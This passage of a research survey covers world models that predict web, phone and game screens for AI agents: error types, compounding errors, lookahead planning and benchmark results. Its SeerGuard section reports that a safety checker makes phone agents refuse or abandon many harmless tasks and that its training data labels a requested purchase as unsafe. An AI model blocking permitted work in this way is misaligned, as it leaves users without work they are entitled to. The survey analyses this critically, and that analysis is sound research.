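A benchmark score doesn't show what is wrong with the wrong predictions. In 2024, Chae and colleagues collected 50 mistaken predictions by their web model, between 8 and 11 from each of the five WebArena sites, and sorted them by hand:

| Type of error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Invented content | 42 | The prediction names particular products that the page does not list |
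| Misunderstood element | 26 | The agent enters a search without clearing the old text, and the model predicts the desired results |
| Too vague | 24 | The user will see a "comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities" |
| Other | 8 | The model describes a page that is several steps further on |

In the search example, the agent typed "restaurants near CMU Posner Hall" into a box that still contained an earlier search, so the site would presumably search for the combined text. The model predicted the result the agent intended and didn't account for the new text being added to the old.

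When a model invents details or predicts vaguely, the cause is often that the current page doesn't show what the next one will contain. If an agent searches a shop for mugs, for example, the model can't tell from the current page which mugs will appear. If it names them anyway, it will probably invent some, but avoiding names altogether may produce a sentence that fits any page. A more useful prediction would describe the structure specifically but leave out the names, such as "a list of mugs, each with a price and an 'Add to cart' button".

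With 50 cases, the three largest shares have standard errors of 6 or 7 points, too large to tell whether misunderstanding or vagueness is more common. The shares also don't measure how often the model is wrong or what it leaves out. Chae and colleagues measured omissions separately on 100 steps, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their model's predictions covered 43 percent of the sentences in the true descriptions, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o without training for the task.

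### Predicting that actions succeed

Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict "overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action". If an agent clicks a greyed-out "Add to cart" button, for example, such a model might predict that the item is now in the cart. The paper gives no figure for how often WebWorld makes this kind of error.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a prompted language model simulating the game. The agent succeeded at 97 percent of the tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3 percent succeeded. When the agent played the real game directly, it reached 93 percent. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The model replied that the tissue box was now in place,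 and all its later predictions were consistent with that, but in the real game the box stayed in the agent's inventory. Most ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so a mistake about this one command could explain much of the drop.

One hypothesis is that WebWorld makes this error because a filter removed every step without a visible change from its training data, leaving it without examples of actions that do nothing. Ding and colleagues also removed invalid actions from DynaWeb's data. Work in other fields makes the hypothesis plausible. In *MiraBench* (2026), a test of models that generate robot videos, a model showed a robot lifting a milk carton that the real robot had failed to lift. The researchers attribute this to training data that consist mostly of successes. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs, keeps failed runs in its training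 data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs.

However, the filter can't be the whole explanation. The prompted model in ALFWorld made the same mistake without any training on filtered recordings. The filter would also leave out-of-stock messages in the data, because they change the page. Examples of success can mislead even a model that only reads them in its prompt. In two cases from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a model received records of similar actions that had worked, then predicted success for a command that did nothing.

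Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of one model on recordings from a self-hosted site, keeping the ineffective clicks in only one copy's data and using the same number of steps for each. They would first repeat every ineffective click to rule out a slow network as the cause. Both copies would then predict the results of new clicks, only some of which work. If filtering out ineffective clicks contributes to false predictions of success, the copy trained with those clicks should make fewer of them.

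A model should learn to recognize failures without predicting more false ones, which is harder. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran a comparable experiment on robots. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early, and ran each altered version to see whether it failed. Before training on these examples, the model gave 80 percent of 484 failing sequences a score on the success side of its scale. Afterwards, four separately trained models did so for 30 to 43 percent. But in the model with the lowest figure, the share of working sequences scored as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent. On another set of tasks, the model rated under 3 percent of failures as successes, but it also rated 99 percent of successes as failures.

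The source of the failures also mattered. When the failures came from altered recordings, the scores of working and failing actions differed by 0.124. With the same number of failures per task from the robot's own attempts, the difference was only 0.014. For a web model, the closest equivalent would be a page with two recorded clicks, one that works and one that does nothing.

Training on too many examples of clicks that do nothing might also encourage the opposite error, predicting no change when the page changes a lot. Yu and colleagues found that models of phone screens already make this error, including Code2World and a diffusion model.

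### What image generators still get wrong

*AutoGUIWorld* reports a detailed count of the errors made by GPT-Image-2, a recent image generator. A planning model chooses each action and describes its intended effect. The generator edits the current screenshot to match that description, so it doesn't have to predict the effect itself. A Gemini model then checks whether the new screenshot is consistent with the action.

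The check found 1,293 inconsistent results among 42,526 desktop steps, or 3.04 percent. Some of these steps were faulty from the start, for instance because the button to be clicked was not on the screen. Without them, the rate is 2.08 percent, but it varies greatly by action:

| Action | Inconsistent results (%) |
|---|---:|
| Dragging | 7.58 |
| Scrolling | 7.09 |
| Typing text | 6.35 |
| Keyboard shortcuts | 3.23 |
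| Single key presses | 2.16 |
| Clicking | 0.67 |

Typing is difficult for the generator because the exact characters matter. It sometimes replaces a terminal command, name or number with an equally plausible one. It also skips steps. In one example, the agent types the text of a flyer, and the next screenshot shows the flyer with all its formatting already done. Drags and scrolls may have no effect or the wrong effect. Occasionally, the generator damages content that should have stayed the same, as when a shortcut for moving the cursor in a code editor deleted and rearranged the code.

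The true error rates may be higher. The researchers instruct Gemini to give a warning when a change looks unrelated to the action, but they don't explain when to give a failure instead. If the count includes only failures, it misses errors that Gemini marked as warnings. The researchers also don't report how often people agree with Gemini's verdicts.

### How errors compound

In a rollout, the world model W receives a real page only once:

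ôₜ₊₁ = W(oₜ, aₜ), ôₜ₊₂ = W(ôₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), ôₜ₊₃ = W(ôₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂), …

Over many steps, each prediction carries over mistakes from the one before. The problem is well known in robotics and control, where *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes the error as often multiplying with each step.

The simplest way to estimate how errors accumulate is to treat each predicted web page as either right or wrong. If each prediction is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n predictions in a row are all right with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.95, that probability is 60 percent for 10 steps and 21 percent for 30. For half of all 30-step rollouts to be free of errors, each prediction would have to be right 97.7 percent of the time.

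Real errors are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all rollouts consist of easy steps that the model predicts correctly 99 percent of the time, and the other half consist of hard steps that it predicts correctly 91 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 95 percent, but 40 percent of 30-step rollouts have no errors, compared with 21 percent if every step had 95 percent accuracy. Only 6 percent of the hard rollouts have no errors.

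Errors also make further errors more likely. A predicted page that is missing its "Cart" link is unlike the pages the model trained on, so the next prediction may be worse. This determines whether the rest of the rollout is still usable after the first mistake. It doesn't affect the chance of a perfect rollout, since a single mistake already makes the rollout imperfect.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests how an error carries over many steps by planting a false fact in a model's representation of the state. The false fact kept affecting later predictions when the model used each predicted state as input for the next. Its effect faded in a model that works out the intermediate changes without feeding predicted states back in. That approach is better suited to cases where the actions are already known than to cases where an agent must read each predicted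 page before choosing its next action.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A garbled banner disappears when the agent opens another page, while a wrong quantity in the cart persists until checkout. A wrong price matters only if the user has a spending limit. This helps explain why actions chosen in some long rollouts still succeed in the real environment. In *From Word to World* (2025), a model trained on ALFWorld reached a consistency ratio of 96 percent, meaning that actions chosen in the simulation succeeded in the real game almost as often as actions chosen in the game itself. The successful ALFWorld recordings that Long and colleagues used average 21 turns. If errors at each step were independent, a ratio of 96 percent over 21 steps would allow a harmful error on only about one step in 500. *From Word to World* also found that rollouts drift in more open-ended environments, which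 are closer to the web.

An agent can make a model's errors worse by selecting for them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a planner may give a high value to a sequence of actions that would never work in reality, because the model predicts the wrong outcome. If each of three useless actions independently has a 10 percent chance of a falsely favourable prediction, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will look good, and the agent will prefer it.

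### Rollouts on generated phone screens

*GUI-CC*, posted in August 2026, measures how long a phone world model can stand in for a real phone. Of the 12 models it covers, six write HTML, with and without a history of up to three earlier steps, and six generate images without history.

In the first test, the world model starts from a real screen and predicts the screen after each action in a recorded session, using its own earlier predictions as input. The test uses 500 sessions, chosen partly because many of their steps depend on what happened earlier. For each recorded action, a judge model checks whether the generated screen allows it, whether the next screen shows a plausible result, and whether the following action is possible there. The score is the share of the session completed before the first failure. If the "Cart" link vanishes after the second of ten actions and the third action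 needs it, the second step fails and the score is 10 percent, even if the later screens are good.

In the second test, an agent chooses its own actions on the generated screens. It attempts 200 tasks in 30 apps. People had completed all of these tasks on an emulated phone. Each task has milestones, such as finding an item, saving it and finding it again after leaving the app. The score is the share of milestones the agent reaches in order.

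The table gives selected results. "Usable" is the judge's grade for whether a screen is readable and clear enough to operate, and "context kept" its grade for whether pages, selections and saved items persist. Both come from the recorded sessions:

| World model | History | Usable | Context kept | Recorded actions supported (%) | Milestones reached (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 98.2 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
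| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 99.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 99.6 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 99.6 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| Code2World | No | 95.8 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 19.4 |
| Code2World | Yes | 96.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | No | 99.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Flux.2-dev | No | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

No model supported more than 16.7 percent of the recorded actions in sequence. In a ten-step session, that is fewer than two actions. If every step had the same independent chance of passing, 16.7 percent would correspond to a chance of about 63 percent per step, far below the 95 percent in the calculation above.

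Almost all the screens look usable, even those by Flux.2-dev, an image generator that supported none of the recorded actions. The usability judge sees one screenshot and is told to ignore whether it shows the right app or the right result, so a model could get a high grade by returning the old screen unchanged. Flux.2-dev may be doing something close to this, because a judge could identify the type of action from the change in only 4 percent of its steps.

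Every model predicts finer details poorly. The best score for putting the right elements in the right places is 17.8 out of 100, so agents might learn wrong positions from these screens.

GPT-Image-2 did better in *AutoGUIWorld*, which found only about 2 percent of steps inconsistent. In that test, the model received a description of the intended result, and the planner invented the session to suit the generated screens. In *GUI-CC*, it received only the action and had to match what a real app had done. Although the two tests use different devices and judges, the gap suggests that the model can draw most results but often fails to predict which one should follow an action.

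### Can GPT-5.5 judge its own world?

GPT-5.5 has the highest milestone score by a wide margin, at 70.9 percent, but it was also the agent and the judge. With history, it leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 23 points when GPT-5.5 is the agent. In the recorded sessions, which use the same judge but no agent, Claude is slightly ahead. An agent that finds its own model's screens easier to use would explain this pattern better than a biased judge would. Repeating the test with Claude as the agent would help settle the question.

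The number of tasks is also in doubt. The agent test includes two consistency grades, each the average of five yes-or-no criteria per task. All 36 published averages are multiples of 1/120, up to rounding, which is what 24 tasks would produce. A test with 200 tasks would give a much finer scale. If the milestone scores also come from 24 tasks, their standard errors could easily be 7 points.

A more basic problem is that *GUI-CC* doesn't replay the agent's actions on a phone, so reaching a milestone on generated screens doesn't show that the same actions would work there. A model that always predicts success would help the agent reach its milestones, just as the prompted model in ALFWorld did.

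### Why the rollouts failed

*GUI-CC* examined 200 failed rollouts by GPT-5.5 and GPT-Image-2 and assigned each a main cause. In 42 percent, the model lacked knowledge of the app or of Android, such as what opens after a tap on an icon or what a save button does. In 33 percent, a small early mistake grew into repeated searches, frozen screens or a collapsed layout. In 25 percent, the model lost the context, for example by dropping typed text or rearranging the home screen between visits. These causes overlap, since missing knowledge can produce the first mistake and feedback can then make it worse. Both models are general-purpose, so the shares may differ for models trained on phone screens.

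A model that lacks knowledge of an app needs recordings or documentation of that app. A longer history won't help if nothing in it shows what the save button does. Long and colleagues tested this remedy on single steps, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the world model and a judge to grade its predictions out of 100. Adding five similar recorded steps to the prompt raised the grade from 62.8 to 66.5 for phones and from 54.2 to 57.1 for websites. Their full system, Trace2Env, which compiles a reference book from recordings and keeps a written record of the current state, scored 65.1 for phones and 59.6 for websites. The gains on interfaces are therefore modest so far.

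The most direct way to reduce accumulated error is to return to real observations from time to time. *From Word to World* found that this substantially reduces drift. Chae and colleagues did something similar when they searched several steps ahead, comparing alternatives in simulation but carrying out the chosen steps on the real site. However, the agent then needs access to the site, which the simulation was supposed to replace. Shorter rollouts don't require this access, but they provide no practice with long tasks.

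A world model that loses context needs a lasting record of what the agent has typed, chosen and saved, because the current screen may not show it. In ALFWorld, Trace2Env raised the share of tasks that succeeded on replay from 3 to 85 percent, while success inside the simulation fell from 97 to 88 percent. The record kept the tissue box in the agent's inventory after the failed "put" command, and the agent then found the command that works. Trace2Env also includes the reference book, so the gain on replay can't be attributed to the record alone.

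These causes help explain why three steps of history improved consistency more than progress in the recorded sessions. With history, Code2World's grade for keeping context rose from 21.7 to 38.0, but the share of recorded actions it supported rose only from 9.1 to 9.5 percent. The context judge checks whether the generated screens fit together, without comparing them with the real ones, so a rollout that opens the wrong mug's page and stays there can count as consistent. The researchers found many such cases, including rollouts that kept an outdated search or never saved an item.

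The timing of the first failure probably also matters. Most rollouts fail within the first few actions, when there is hardly any history to use. Later, the history consists mainly of the model's own predictions, so it can preserve errors as easily as correct information.

History was more useful when the agent chose its own actions. It raised GPT-5.5's milestone score by 20 points and Code2World's by 13. An agent can adapt to a screen that differs from the real app, whereas a recorded action fails if its button is missing. But adding history lowered the milestone score of an 8-billion-parameter HTML model by Xu, Huang and colleagues from 22.6 to 19.9 percent.

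## Does looking ahead improve an agent's choice of action?

Lookahead starts every step from a real page, but its predictions must still be good enough to tell a better action from a worse one. Each step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes k candidate actions.
2. The world model predicts the result of each.
3. The value model scores each predicted result against the user's instruction.
4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score, observes the real page that follows and starts again.

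Chae and colleagues write the choice as

âₜ = argmaxᵢ V(I, oₜ, aₜⁱ, ôₜ₊₁ⁱ),

where V is the value model, I the instruction and ôₜ₊₁ⁱ the predicted result of candidate i.

WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, uses a language model after the first step to remove candidate actions that look irrelevant. GPT-4o then scores each predicted result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages the scores over several predictions and scorings. The loop ends when the agent issues a stop action, reaches the step limit or repeats an action more than three times.

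### Three candidates and one wrong prediction

Suppose the blue mug is in the cart, and the user wants to buy it with a voucher. The policy proposes three clicks, and the value model scores each predicted result four times (all numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Predicted result | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| "Add voucher" | A field for the code opens | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Continue" | The delivery page opens, with no voucher field | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
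| "Buy now" | The shop charges the full price | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent correctly clicks "Add voucher". If the world model wrongly predicted that "Buy now" completes the order with the voucher applied, the value model might score this prediction 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, an average of 0.875, and the agent would buy the mug at full price. WebWorld's tendency to predict success would produce this kind of error.

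Other errors do no harm because they don't change which candidate comes first. For example, if the world model wrongly predicted a voucher field on the delivery page, and the average for "Continue" rose to 0.4, the agent would still click "Add voucher".

### The first web systems

In 2024, Chae and colleagues tested lookahead on WebArena's 812 tasks, with at most five actions per task. Lookahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8 to 16.6 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4 to 13.5 percent. The gains are 2.2 and 2.6 standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance.

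An earlier agent that searches in the real environment did better, raising its success rate from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. But it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for lookahead, and its language-model fees were 6.8 times as high. Chae and colleagues attribute the higher fees to the search agent's use of screenshots. They took its figures from the paper that introduced it, so the times may reflect different hardware.

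The gains varied by site. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 11.6 to 22.3 percent on the map site but only from 18.8 to 19.3 percent on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shop's varied search results are harder to predict. When they added lookahead to an existing agent on Mind2Web, the share of tasks completed without a mistake rose from 15.3 to 25.4 percent on familiar websites, from 6.2 to 8.5 percent on unfamiliar websites, and from 9.5 to 10.1 percent in unfamiliar subject areas. Accuracy on single steps improved by about 3 to 4 points in all three cases.

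Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on VisualWebArena and on two sets of tasks on live websites, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live. GPT-4o scored the predictions throughout, while the world model varied. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results are:

| World model | VisualWebArena (of 233) | Online-Mind2Web (of 100) | Mind2Web-Live (of 104) | Total (of 437) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
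| None | 41 | 26 | 21 | 88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40 | 31 | 20 | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49 | 31 | 19 | 99 |
| Dreamer-7B | 51 | 35 | 25 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 37 | 26 | 117 |

(For GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, the headline figure corresponds to 55 tasks, but the results for the three sites add up to 54.)

No single benchmark of the three is large enough to show a clear gain for GPT-4o. Across all three, the gain is 6.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is good evidence that the whole system helps. Dreamer-7B, a much smaller model, completed six fewer tasks than GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Further training on steps from the VisualWebArena sites raised Dreamer-7B's result on that benchmark from 51 to 54, equal to GPT-4o's.

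Real search still did best on VisualWebArena, with 61 tasks, but it is impractical on live sites. WebDreamer took between 179 and 234 seconds per task, two to three times as long as acting without lookahead and about a quarter as long as real search.

Gu and colleagues also removed the predictions and had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this worked slightly better than acting without comparing candidates but much worse than the full system.

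WebDreamer still beat the plain agent on Online-Mind2Web when it predicted two or three steps ahead, but by less than when it predicted one. Gu and colleagues found that the policy often proposed actions that sounded useful but weren't available on the predicted page. After "Buy now", for example, it might propose entering the voucher, although the order has already gone through. Every branch then looks promising, so the scores no longer distinguish between them.

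### Comparing five actions, with and without predictions

Lookahead changes two things at once, because the agent compares several actions and also receives predictions about them. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* separates these on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. GPT-4o proposed and ranked the actions, and the predictions came from the model trained by predicted-state matching. The percentages fit a set of 165 tasks:

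| Agent | Tasks completed | Success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One action per step | 23 | 13.94 |
| Best of five actions | 36 | 21.82 |
| Best of five, with predicted states | 47 | 28.48 |

More than half of the total gain came from comparing five actions without any predictions. The predictions added 11 tasks, or 6.7 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.218 · 0.782/165 + 0.285 · 0.715/165) ≈ 4.8 points,

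so the gain is only 1.4 standard errors, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to +16 points. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a paired test could be more favourable. It would pass the usual threshold if at most 31 tasks had different outcomes in the two versions, for example if the predictions gained 21 tasks and lost 10. If the outcomes were independent, we would expect about 62 such tasks. The real number is probably lower, but the paper doesn't report it.

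The total gain from 23 to 47 tasks is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but how much of it comes from the predictions is uncertain. The test did not include WebWorld or Dreamer-7B, so it also doesn't show whether the matching objective helps agents more than other kinds of training.

The same paper uses WebPRMBench to test the ranking of actions on a larger scale, without running an agent. Each case has one preferred action and four rejected ones. Pairwise accuracy is how often the value model ranks the preferred action above a single rejected one, and best-of-five accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred action above all four.

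| Value model | Predicted states | Pairwise (%) | Best of five (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | None | 69.27 | 26.76 |
| | WebWorld-8B | 68.39 | 36.76 |
| | Predicted-state matching | 74.07 | 42.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | None | 77.61 | 42.78 |
| | WebWorld-8B | 75.61 | 51.53 |
| | Predicted-state matching | 80.06 | 54.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to rank actions | None | 82.02 | 55.80 |
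| | WebWorld-8B | 85.48 | 67.63 |
| | Predicted-state matching | 89.36 | 72.70 |

WebWorld's predictions lowered the untrained models' pairwise accuracy but raised their best-of-five accuracy. This can happen when the mistakes are concentrated in fewer cases. For example, suppose there are two cases, each comparing the correct action with four others. A value model that gets three comparisons right in each case has a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent, but it never ranks the correct action first. If it instead gets all four right in the first case and only one in the second, its pairwise accuracy drops to 62.5 percent, but it ranks the correct action first in half the cases. An agent choosing among five actions needs best-of-five accuracy, so WebWorld's predictions helped on average for this purpose.

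On some test cases, the predictions lowered both measures of accuracy. For the untrained 3B model on Mind2Web cases, pairwise accuracy fell from 76.40 to 65.84 percent and best-of-five accuracy fell from 36.93 to 32.81 percent.

The rows without predictions come from the paper on WebArbiter, a separate value model, so small differences in set-up may also contribute to the gap. The 7B version of WebArbiter, trained to write out its reasoning about each action, reaches 89.19 and 74.60 percent without predicted states. Training the value model better can therefore help about as much on this test as adding predictions.

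### Small pages and strong agents

On the small pages of MiniWoB++, success rose slightly, from 64.3 to 65.5 percent, with WebWorld as the world model and GPT-4o as the value model. It reached 67.5 percent when Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the value model, but they did not test GPT-5 ranking the actions without predictions, so the increase may come from GPT-5's own judgment of the actions. With GPT-4o as the world model, success was 63.8 percent, and with GPT-5 it was 64.5 percent. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would explain. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for generating training data, but these pages are a poor test of foresight because the effect of ticking a box is usually obvious.

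Xu and colleagues tested lookahead on AndroidWorld with agents of different strength. Each agent proposed three actions, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the predicted results. The first four rows use M3A, a simple framework for running an agent, and the last uses Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which reasons more and checks its own work:

| Agent | Alone (%) | Change descriptions (%) | Whole-screen descriptions (%) | Code (%) |
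|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained the most, 16 to 17 points with text predictions. With 116 tasks, that is the only gain clearly larger than chance would explain. Code predictions helped little on these unfamiliar apps, even though they scored high on fidelity. *The GUI Is Not the State* also found only small gains from Code2World on this benchmark.

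Unlike the WebArena-Lite test, this one has no control in which the agent compares three actions without predictions, so some of Gemini's gain may come from the comparison alone. Lookahead also increased token use and run time. For GPT-5.4, predictions written as change descriptions multiplied the tokens per task by 22 and the run time by almost 5, and predictions written as code multiplied the run time by 14.

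The last row shows that lookahead can hurt an agent that already chooses well. Suppose the first choice is right with probability p. Lookahead repairs a wrong first choice with probability r and replaces a right one with a wrong one with probability h. The accuracy of each step then changes by

(1 − p)r − ph.

Lookahead helps when r is larger than h if p is 0.5, but r has to be more than nine times h if p is 0.9. Xu and colleagues observed such harmful replacements. The agent proposed the right action, but the world model predicted a wrong result for it, especially when the result depended on app-specific rules.

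### Where lookahead fails

Lookahead can fail because the candidate actions are poor, the predictions are wrong, the value model scores the predicted states inaccurately, or the agent doesn't use the predictions. Each cause has a different remedy, and several experiments help to distinguish between them.

**Poor candidates.** No prediction can help when every proposed action is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this limit on recorded steps. The last column gives the share of steps where at least one of three proposed actions was right:

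| Agent | One action (%) | Best of three, no predictions (%) | With change descriptions (%) | With code (%) | One of three right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 75.2 |

Even perfect lookahead could add only 3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and less than 2 for the largest Qwen model, because these models tend to propose the same action three times. Gemini 3 Flash could gain up to 25 points, which fits its large improvement on AndroidWorld. Its result with code is less credible because it equals that 25-point limit to two decimal places, both overall and in each of the three test groups. To reach the limit, the value model would have had to choose a right action every time one was available. The figures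 could be a copying error.

Looking ahead can't help an agent choose a correct action that was never proposed. One remedy is to propose more actions. With predictions written as code, accuracy was still rising at 16 candidates. Another is to predict the result of using every element on the screen before the policy proposes anything. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's step accuracy from 56.0 to 70.4 percent. Choosing perfectly among nine of its own proposals would have reached only 66.0 percent. But a screen has 35 elements on average, and the method used about 55 times as many tokens. Some of the gain may also have come from letting the agent choose from a list of elements, which may have made it easier to tap the right place.

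**Wrong predictions.** The cleanest measurement of what better predictions would add comes from text games. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, studied the household game ALFWorld. Their value model estimates the probability that the current policy will eventually complete the task from a given state s:

V(s) = Pr(success | s).

The value of an action is then the average of V over the states it may lead to. At each step, the policy proposed four actions, and the agent chose among them in different ways:

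| How the agent chose | Success (%) |
|---|---:|
| One proposed action, without comparison | 54.4 |
| Most frequent of the four | 56.9 |
| Value of the state predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Value of the state predicted by a trained world model | 66.4 |
| Value of the true next state | 70.4 |

The policy and value model stayed the same throughout. Training the world model added 4.7 points, and replacing its predictions with the true next states added another 4.0. The remaining failures, about 30 percent, can't come from wrong predictions of the next state, so fixing them would require better candidate actions or better scoring.

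The trained model exactly predicted 99.7 percent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. The world model's training data included the results of actions the policy had proposed but not chosen, which most recorded web data lacks.

Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten candidate actions and asked it to pick the correct one. It chose correctly 53 percent of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73 percent when it also saw the true result of every action. So even with perfect predictions, it chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases.

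On WebPRMBench, the same predictions can help or harm depending on the value model. In the Mind2Web cases, WebWorld's predicted states lowered the untrained 7B value model's pairwise accuracy from 77.79 to 73.09 percent but raised the trained version's from 85.14 to 89.74 percent. Some of the harm therefore comes from a value model that has not learned to use the predictions.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, text predictions led the value model to give high scores to waiting. Gemini 3 Flash then chose the right type of action 64 percent of the time, down from 77 percent, although its taps became more accurate.

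A value model can help even if it misjudges some pairs of actions. The one used by Gao and colleagues ordered only 57 percent of 195 pairs correctly, but most of its scores differed very little. In the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it was right 11 times. But it was trained on outcomes from the same game, whereas web agents usually rely on a general language model that hasn't been trained on how often the agent succeeds from a given page.

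In ordinary lookahead, a program calls the world model for every candidate action. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* instead lets the agent decide when to call it. The study tested nine vision-language models on indoor navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and two grid puzzles, and separately on questions about images. None of the tasks involved a website or an app.

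In the puzzles, navigation and robot tasks, the world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. Most agents except the GPT-5 models still did worse on average when they could use it. Some agents called it in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Larger GPT models called it less often than smaller ones, while the Llama models called it most but gained little. Requiring agents to call the world model did not reliably improve their results. Some requested a prediction for the wrong action, misinterpreted the prediction or failed to act on it.

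Interface agents have similar difficulty revising a choice. When Chae and colleagues showed the policy a prediction for its single proposed action and let it reconsider, success on map tasks rose only from 11.6 to 13.4 percent. Success was 22.3 percent when the system chose among several scored candidates instead. In Xu and colleagues' version of this test, Qwen3-VL-8B corrected few of its mistakes after reading a description of the predicted screen. Its step accuracy was 57.1 percent when it reconsidered every step, and 61.3 percent when the system used the world model only at steps where the agent was uncertain, about one in eight.

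### Moving the comparison into training

Lookahead requires extra computation for every decision. Gao and colleagues also used the values of predicted states to train the policy, so that it could later act without a world model. At about 8,000 points in new games, they rewarded the proposed action with the highest predicted value. The policy's success rate without lookahead rose from 57.1 to 65.3 percent, close to the 66.4 percent achieved with lookahead. When they rewarded the most frequent action instead, the rate was 56.9 percent, so the gain came from the predicted values, not just extra training.

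In the full method, the policy, value model and world model keep learning together from real games. The success rate in ALFWorld reached 87.5 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the same reinforcement learning without a world model. In ScienceWorld, a harder text game, it reached 52.9 percent, compared with 39.3 percent. The agent still trains mainly on real actions and outcomes rather than on long predicted rollouts. Nobody has yet reported results for this method on web pages, where the next observation is harder to predict than in these games.

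### Stopping a harmful action

Predictions can also help an agent decide whether to act at all. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to stop phone agents before they do something harmful. It first rejects openly dangerous requests. Then, for each action the agent proposes, a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B describes the likely result, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the model labels the action unsafe, the agent stops and refuses the task.

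They tested three agents on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk tasks that an agent should refuse and 100 low-risk tasks that it should complete. One of their summary scores is

α · (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) · (share of low-risk tasks refused),

for several values of α. Two values are enough to work out both shares, and another score gives the share of low-risk tasks completed:

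| Agent | High-risk tasks completed (%) | Low-risk tasks completed (%) | Low-risk tasks refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 | 42 | 0 |
| with SeerGuard | 13 | 34 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 92 | 1 |
| with SeerGuard | 13 | 65 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 93 | 0 |
| with SeerGuard | 16 | 69 | 26 |

SeerGuard prevents about two thirds of the harmful completions. It also leads GPT-5.1 to complete 27 fewer of the 100 harmless tasks and Gemini 24 fewer, though Yu, Yuan and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. The training data may explain some of this loss. In one example, the user asks to buy a white T-shirt and the agent clicks the checkout button, but the data labels the click "unsafe" because a payment page follows. A model that learned this rule would also block other purchases that users ask for.

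Checking individual actions provides almost all of the protection. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this check alone reduced completed high-risk tasks from 43 to 13 percent, while screening requests alone reduced them only to 38 percent. When Qwen3-VL-8B without the special training did the checking, about as many high-risk tasks got through (14 percent), but it refused 29 percent of the low-risk ones, so the training mainly reduced false alarms.

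It is less clear that the predictions make the system safer, because the tests include no version that labels actions without first describing their results. On a separate test of detecting unsafe sessions in recorded phone use, a model trained only to predict screens had an F1 score of 0.594, lower than the 0.667 of Qwen3-VL-8B without further training. SeerGuard's model, which was also trained on examples of risk, scored 0.723. The system takes about 1.7 seconds to check an action, since it examines only the one the agent is about to take.

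## Can agents be trained inside a predicted environment?

A world model can also provide practice, in which case the agent needs it only during training.

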